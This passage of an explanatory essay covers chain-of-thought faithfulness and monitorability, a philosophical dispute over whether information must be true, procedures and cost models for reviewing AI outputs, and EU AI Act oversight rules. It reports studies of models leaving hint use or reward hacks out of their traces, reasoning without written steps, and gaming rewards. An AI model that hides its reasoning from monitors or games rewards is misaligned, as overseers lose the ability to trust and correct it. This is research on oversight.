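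A flag from this detector, like a flag on a file, is less reliable when what it detects is rare. If half of all runs use a hint, 96% of flags are right. If only 1% do, then in 10,000 runs the detector flags about 99 of the 100 that use a hint and about 376 of the other 9,900, so only 21% of flags are right. At that rate, clearances are much more reliable than flags, since fewer than one in 10,000 cleared runs would use a hint.

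The detector may also do worse outside the experiment. The runs with hints involved harder maths problems than the runs without, and o3 may have picked up on that difference. METR also had to tell the models to use the hints, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and it thinks these instructions left oddities in the traces that made detection easier.

The evidence about human readers is indirect. An AI model can read thousands of long traces closely, but a reviewer with ten minutes can't. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted half of the wrong assertions, even though each was only a line of code. METR's researchers knew exactly how their experiment worked, but they were still unsure about some traces because those traces strongly suggested that the model had simply solved the problem.

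### Omissions and false statements

A trace that omits a hint and a trace that attributes the answer to a dream both fail the usual test, but only the second has to contain a false statement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse the two. A model does many calculations in parallel, and a written explanation can include only some of them. An omission therefore shows that a trace is incomplete, but the rest may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

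Researchers gave hints to three small language models, and the usual test classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then tested those traces in two other ways. The first replaces the whole trace with three dots and checks whether the model's answer changes, which would mean that the model had relied on the trace. The answer often changed for fewer than 20% of traces, though the share was higher for some models and hints. The second makes the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer. The results vary a lot, but they show that a trace can omit the hint and still contain reasoning that affected the answer.

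Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase over a single trace as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But more traces would raise the chance of at least one mention even if each trace was unlikely to mention the hint. If each had an independent 13% chance, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but a reviewer who read only one trace would miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra traces made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that those traces may be unfaithful.

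Like paltering, an omission can mislead even when every sentence in a trace is true. A reader who assumes that the trace lists everything that influenced the answer will reach a false conclusion. Neither the veridicality thesis nor alethic neutrality gives a reason to fault such a trace.

### The dream as a report and as evidence

The trace that credits a dream does contain a false statement, so under the veridicality thesis that statement is not information about how the model reached 23. A reader can still learn from the trace that the model multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7, and can infer that these numbers came from something other than the maths problem. Floridi would call this non-primary information, because the trace is about a maths problem but gives evidence about the process that produced the trace.

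Under alethic neutrality, the sentence about the dream is information, but it is false and points the reader to the wrong source. The trace also carries natural information about hint use, because this arithmetic is much more likely to appear when the model has used the hint. The false sentence may carry some too. If models tend to mention dreams when they have a number they can't derive from the problem, a mention of a dream is evidence that they used a hint.

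On either view, a reader can learn more from the trace if the model needed to write the steps down. When using a hint requires written reasoning, a model that reaches the hinted answer must have done some of that reasoning in the trace. If the hint is easy to use, the model may already have the answer before it starts writing, and the written steps may have had no effect on the answer. For this reason, METR expects traces to be less useful for detecting simple influences, such as a job applicant's race affecting how a model rates their CV.

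### Newer models write down less

METR's finding of three doubtful runs in 21,272 applies only to hints that a model can't use without written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers read traces for signs of misbehaviour, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, later found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer traces usually made them more so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Even an unfaithful trace can therefore make a model more monitorable.

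AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. Such a model would probably not need written reasoning for the donkey brainteaser, or for most of METR's other hints.

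AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of a trace when instructed to, although this remains difficult over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their traces. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

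OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links the change to how developers improve models. As a model gets better at predicting text during pretraining, it can work out more without writing a trace. Later training can increase its control over what the trace contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was not intentional.

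Training can also make a trace less revealing when developers reward or penalize what it contains. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental training run of this kind. The share of the model's reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a reward without properly doing the task) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without such rewards or penalties, that share stayed about the same. A detector's error rates measured before such training would therefore be a poor guide to its performance afterwards.

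Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, got the opposite effect by training models with a reward for traces that have high mutual information with the model's output. Such traces reduce a reader's uncertainty about what the model will produce. They tried this on three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring, and all three improved. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the trace is true. A trace in which 23 comes from a dream predicts the answer 23 just as well as one in which it comes from the hint, so this training could make traces more informative without making their account of the model's reasoning more accurate.

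## How each view would have a reviewer treat a wrong output

Defenders of both views can agree on what a reader learns from a false comment or from a trace that credits a dream, so they may disagree only about what to call "information". If so, it is unclear why reviewers who hold different views should act differently.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A dispute is verbal, in his broad sense, if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes. One person says that she lied, thinking that any false statement is a lie, and another says that she didn't. They agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how much blame she deserves, so only the word "lie" divides them. The test has three steps:

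1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence that the two sides still disagree about, that was part of the original dispute, and that doesn't just raise another disagreement about a word.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about something else. If there isn't, the dispute is verbal.

In *A Floridian dilemma*, Søe applies the test to Floridi and to Don Fallis, who defends alethic neutrality. Søe first replaces "information" with each side's own definition. Floridi's claim becomes "truthful data must be truthful to be truthful data", and Fallis's becomes "content in general doesn't have to be true to be content", neither of which anyone could deny. Søe then uses a variant of the test for questions of the form "What is X?", which gives each side its own word. Information₁ is well-formed, meaningful and truthful data, and information₂ is content of any kind, true or false.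 Floridi accepts that information₂ exists, though he calls it semantic content, and Fallis accepts that some of it is true. They disagree only about which of the two should be called "information", so Søe concludes that the dispute is verbal.

Søe tests the definitions, but the same test can be applied to the arguments for each view. Restated without the word "information", Dretske's starting point is that nobody can know a falsehood, which defenders of neutrality accept. Scarantino and Piccinini's argument from psychology becomes the claim that a theory of the mind needs one category for both true and false representations, which Floridi has no reason to deny. Both sides also accept that a chemist loses something valuable when a copyist replaces truths with falsehoods. Some disagreements remain, such as whether a person can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise, but people can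 take either side of that question however they use the word "information". Søe's verdict therefore seems right.

Chalmers adds that a verbal dispute is not *merely* verbal if something depends on the outcome. People may have serious practical reasons to care about what a term covers. For example, a team that keeps a record its members trust as information about their software has to decide what may go into the record.

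### Misleading truths

For Søe, how to treat misleading truths depends on whether information must be true. A police officer asks a man whether he knows where the bank robber is. The man is the robber, and he truthfully answers, "He is not far away". The officer infers that the robber is somebody else. Søe calls the answer true disinformation, because the robber meant to mislead. If the officer repeats the answer to a colleague in good faith, the colleague receives true misinformation. Søe defines both terms by whether a statement misleads, whereas Floridi defines them by whether it is false.

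This leaves Floridi with a dilemma. If he denies that true misinformation and true disinformation exist, Søe argues, philosophers would have to rewrite much of what they have established about lying and misleading. If he accepts that they exist, his definition counts them as information but excludes false misinformation. Søe finds this incoherent because both mislead people in the same way.

Adding "non-misleading" to the definition wouldn't solve the problem. A person who says "Lovely weather" in a storm conveys something true by saying something false. Floridi's truth requirement excludes this remark even though it misleads no one. Floridi also couldn't say that disinformation exists only when it actually misleads someone, because his definition of information doesn't depend on anyone receiving it. Søe therefore recommends defining information as content in general, so that it includes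 every kind of misinformation and disinformation.

Floridi has a better reply than Søe allows. He can say that the same answer is information about where the robber is and misleads the officer about who the man is. If the dispute about "information" is verbal, the dispute about whether to call the robber's answer "misinformation" may be too.

Suppose a tool correctly reports that a function passes all 40 of its tests, but none of the tests uses empty input. Under both views, the report is information, and an engineer who concludes from it that the function can handle empty input has made a mistake. As with paltering, a reviewer can't catch this just by sorting comments into true and false.

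### Two procedures

Floridi, Lundgren, and Scarantino and Piccinini don't say how a reviewer should handle AI outputs. The following procedures are inferences from their views. A reviewer could accept one view and still follow the procedure that fits the other.

Floridi uses the phrase "semantic erosion", in a passage that Lundgren quotes, for the way falsehoods can reduce the information in a repository. If only truths are information, a record of information should contain only truths. This suggests a procedure that might be called *verify first*:

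1. Treat a new output as content only, and keep it outside the record.
2. Check its claims one at a time.
3. Add the claims that pass to the record.
4. If a claim fails, record the failure as a fact about the source.

If false content is also information, there is no reason to keep an output out of the record until somebody has checked it. But a reader needs to know how far to trust it. Lundgren keeps true information as a variety of information, which supports labelling entries as true or false. Scarantino and Piccinini's account of natural signs supports a second label for how reliable the source is. This suggests a procedure that might be called *label and keep*:

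1. Enter the output in the record at once, labelled "unchecked", with its source and how often that source is right about such things.
2. Use whatever it offers before the check, such as a place to look or a probability.
3. Check its claims one at a time, and change each label to "true" or "false".
4. Update the source's reliability.

### Outputs A and B under each procedure

The table follows the two code-review comments through both procedures.

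| What happens | Verify first | Label and keep |
|---|---|---|
| Output A arrives: "the function crashes on empty input because of line 40". | The engineer holds it outside the record. | The engineer enters it as "unchecked". |
| The engineer runs the function on empty input, and it crashes. | They record that the function crashes on empty input. | They label this half of the comment "true". |
| They change line 40, the crash persists, and they trace it to line 43. | They record that line 43 causes the crash, and note in the tool's log that it was three lines off. | They label the other half "false", add the correct line, and update the tool's reliability. |
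| Output B arrives: "line 52 leaks memory". | They hold it outside the record. | They enter it as "unchecked". |
| They find the place where the program releases the memory. | They record that line 52 doesn't leak, and note a false report in the tool's log. | They label the comment "false" and update the tool's reliability. |

Under both procedures, the engineer runs the same tests, repairs line 43, leaves line 52 alone, and ends up knowing the same facts about the tool. The procedures differ in what the engineer calls information. Under the veridicality thesis, the claim about the crash was information from the start, but the claim about line 40 and all of Output B never were. Under alethic neutrality, both comments have been information since they arrived, although one is partly false and the other entirely false.

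The procedures seem to lead to different results if the engineer must decide whether to release the program before checking Output B. Suppose two-thirds of the tool's leak reports are right. With label and keep, the record shows a probable leak, and the engineer may delay the release or watch the program's memory use afterwards. With verify first, the record contains nothing about a leak, so an engineer who relies on it alone will release the program.

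However, the engineer can verify two facts about Output B as soon as it arrives: the tool reported a leak at line 52, and two-thirds of such reports are right. Both facts can go into a record of only true statements, and they give the engineer the same reasons to delay the release. The two views lead to different decisions only if the engineer treats an unverified report as no evidence.

Some differences remain for people who use the record later. With label and keep, a colleague who searches for "memory leak" finds Output B with the label "false". With verify first, they find a statement that line 52 doesn't leak, and see the tool's mistake only if they open its log.

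### What can go wrong

Verifying first can make a reviewer miss useful leads. Line 40 is only three lines from the fault, so an engineer who won't use Output A until they have verified all of it misses a good hint. Lundgren's objection about juries and weather forecasts also becomes a practical problem, because the engineer can't tell which comments are information until they check them, and they may never check most of them.

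A defender of veridicality can answer that the engineer can use content that isn't yet information, just as a detective can follow a rumour. This is a good answer, but it changes the procedure, because the engineer needs to know the source, subject and reliability of each of 200 waiting comments to decide which to check first. The comments kept out of the record then carry the same labels that a defender of neutrality would give them in the record.

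Label and keep has the opposite weakness, since a false statement may keep influencing readers after someone corrects it. As evidence about people, Lundgren cites Thorson's study, in which discredited political claims continued to shape attitudes. Lundgren grants that an attitude may not be a belief, but thinks that a person's attitude to a politician affects which claims about that politician they accept. This is weak evidence about how a corrected statement would affect an engineer's opinion of line 40.

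The evidence about AI readers is more direct, and it matters because AI tools increasingly read project records too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites two studies of language models. In one, models grading other outputs stayed close to earlier scores even when warned to disregard them. In the other, models reviewing code were worse at detecting faults when the code came with misleading metadata. Removing the metadata restored their performance, but warning them about it did not. A "false" label is a kind of warning, so these results support removing false text from what a model reads.

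Verify first doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the engineer has already read Output A, and keeping it out of the record protects only later readers. If the record omits every trace of it, a colleague may suspect line 40 again and repeat the test. The team can prevent this by noting in the record that line 40 is not the cause, which both procedures allow because it is true. A team can also combine the two procedures by keeping false comments, with their labels, in a log for studying the tool and leaving them out of the record that everyone uses for the code.

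### How much to check

Both procedures include a check, but neither view implies how long it should take. Lijo treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there. In his model, an AI draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it and *R* minutes to repair it, while an error they miss costs *c* minutes later. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is

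1 − e^(−V/κ).

Each further minute is therefore less likely to reveal an error than the one before. A reviewer who wants to minimize the total expected time, including later costs, should check only if *q* is above a threshold:

q† = κ / (c − R).

Above the threshold q†, the best amount of time to spend is κ × ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if the reviewer misses it, so the threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

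| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 33% | 18.3 minutes | 0.85% |

The last column barely changes because the reviewer always stops at the same point, when the chance that the draft still contains a missed error is too low to justify another minute. In this model, a more accurate AI system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, unless it becomes so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that get through. If the search took 2 minutes on average instead of 5, only 0.34% of drafts would still contain an error. This is a reason to prefer tools that attach a failing test to each reported fault.

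A reviewer who misjudges the error rate loses time, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. Suppose the true rate is well above the threshold and a reviewer believes it is ten times lower than it is. They spend about 12 minutes less on each draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

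A reviewer needs good evidence that the error rate is below the threshold before they stop checking altogether. For a threshold of 0.85%, Lijo calculates that they would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding an error to be 95% confident.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions, including that each draft has at most one important error and that a reviewer never "corrects" something that was right. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, the formula for the best time no longer holds, but trusting a system too much still never reduces the number of errors that get through.

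Lijo also calculates how quickly errors must be corrected for careless work to save time overall. In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved an average of 11.5 minutes each but gave about 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 consultants. Using GPT-4 therefore saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than 47 minutes to correct.

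### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and collected no data on people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had drafted from company filings. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could look up figures in the filings one line at a time. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

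When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always looked up either every figure or none. At a rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it looked up every figure.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error, and told it that the error rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of the reviews and missed 9 of the 12 errors. When it reviewed the same drafts knowing that the true rate was 30%, it caught all 12. By the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The false rate made the reviewer look things up less often, but the reviewer was no worse at recognizing an error once it had looked up the relevant line.

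In a third version, Lijo again gave the false rate but also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. Seven of the 12 errors still got through. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. For this reviewer, an "unverified" label did little good without a rule about what to do next. This counts against label and keep, although one model following explicit prices is weak evidence about how an engineer would behave.

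A second AI reviewer can also make answers worse. In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), language models reviewed another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 786 of which it had answered correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 right ones to wrong, leaving 762 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and changed 66 right ones to wrong, leaving 813. Each reviewer had scored 803 when answering the questions alone. An engineer therefore can't choose an AI reviewer by its own test scores, and has to count both the errors it corrects and the right answers it makes wrong.

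Bui and Mai also show that a small check may be enough to choose between two tools without showing whether either is good. Two ways of reviewing 48 forecast reports gave different answers on only five. Checking those five proved that both were right equally often, but checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight. An engineer who checks only the comments on which two tools differ will miss the errors they share.

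### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates what a reviewer must be able to learn about a "high-risk" system and how they can oversee it. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and systems used in areas like asylum and criminal proceedings. The rules would probably not cover an ordinary code-review tool.

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. It didn't change the wording of the two relevant articles. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

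According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must come with instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" for deployers, the organizations that use it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The correctness requirement applies to the instructions, not to every output. The article thus allows for some wrong outputs and obliges the provider, the company that supplies the system, to help deployers judge how often they occur. But it doesn't list the metrics, so it is unclear whether a provider must report how often the system raises false alarms, which an engineer needs to know to interpret a flag.

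The phrase "correct information" would be redundant if information had to be true. The 2026 regulation also provides for fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to the EU's AI Office. The legislators evidently use "information" in its neutral sense and require truth separately. Floridi could reply that lawyers, like scientists, speak loosely. The regulation also requires voluntary replies to the AI Office to be "correct and not misleading". These are separate requirements, and Søe's bank robber would meet only the first.

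According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to verify an output before acting on it. It comes closest to a verify-first rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement in policing and border control.

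Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt that awareness of the bias is enough, and they argue that by giving the duty concerning it to providers, the Act puts it on the wrong party, or at least on too few. Providers control a system's design, but automation bias also depends on a reviewer's motivation and on how their organization arranges the work, which deployers control. The Act requires deployers to choose competent people for oversight, but it doesn't give them this duty.

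They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, an authority would need to know the right decision, which often nobody can establish. They propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. For example, the standards could draw on the trial in which physicians did better when warned about individual recommendations, and require more specific warnings than a general reminder that the system makes mistakes.
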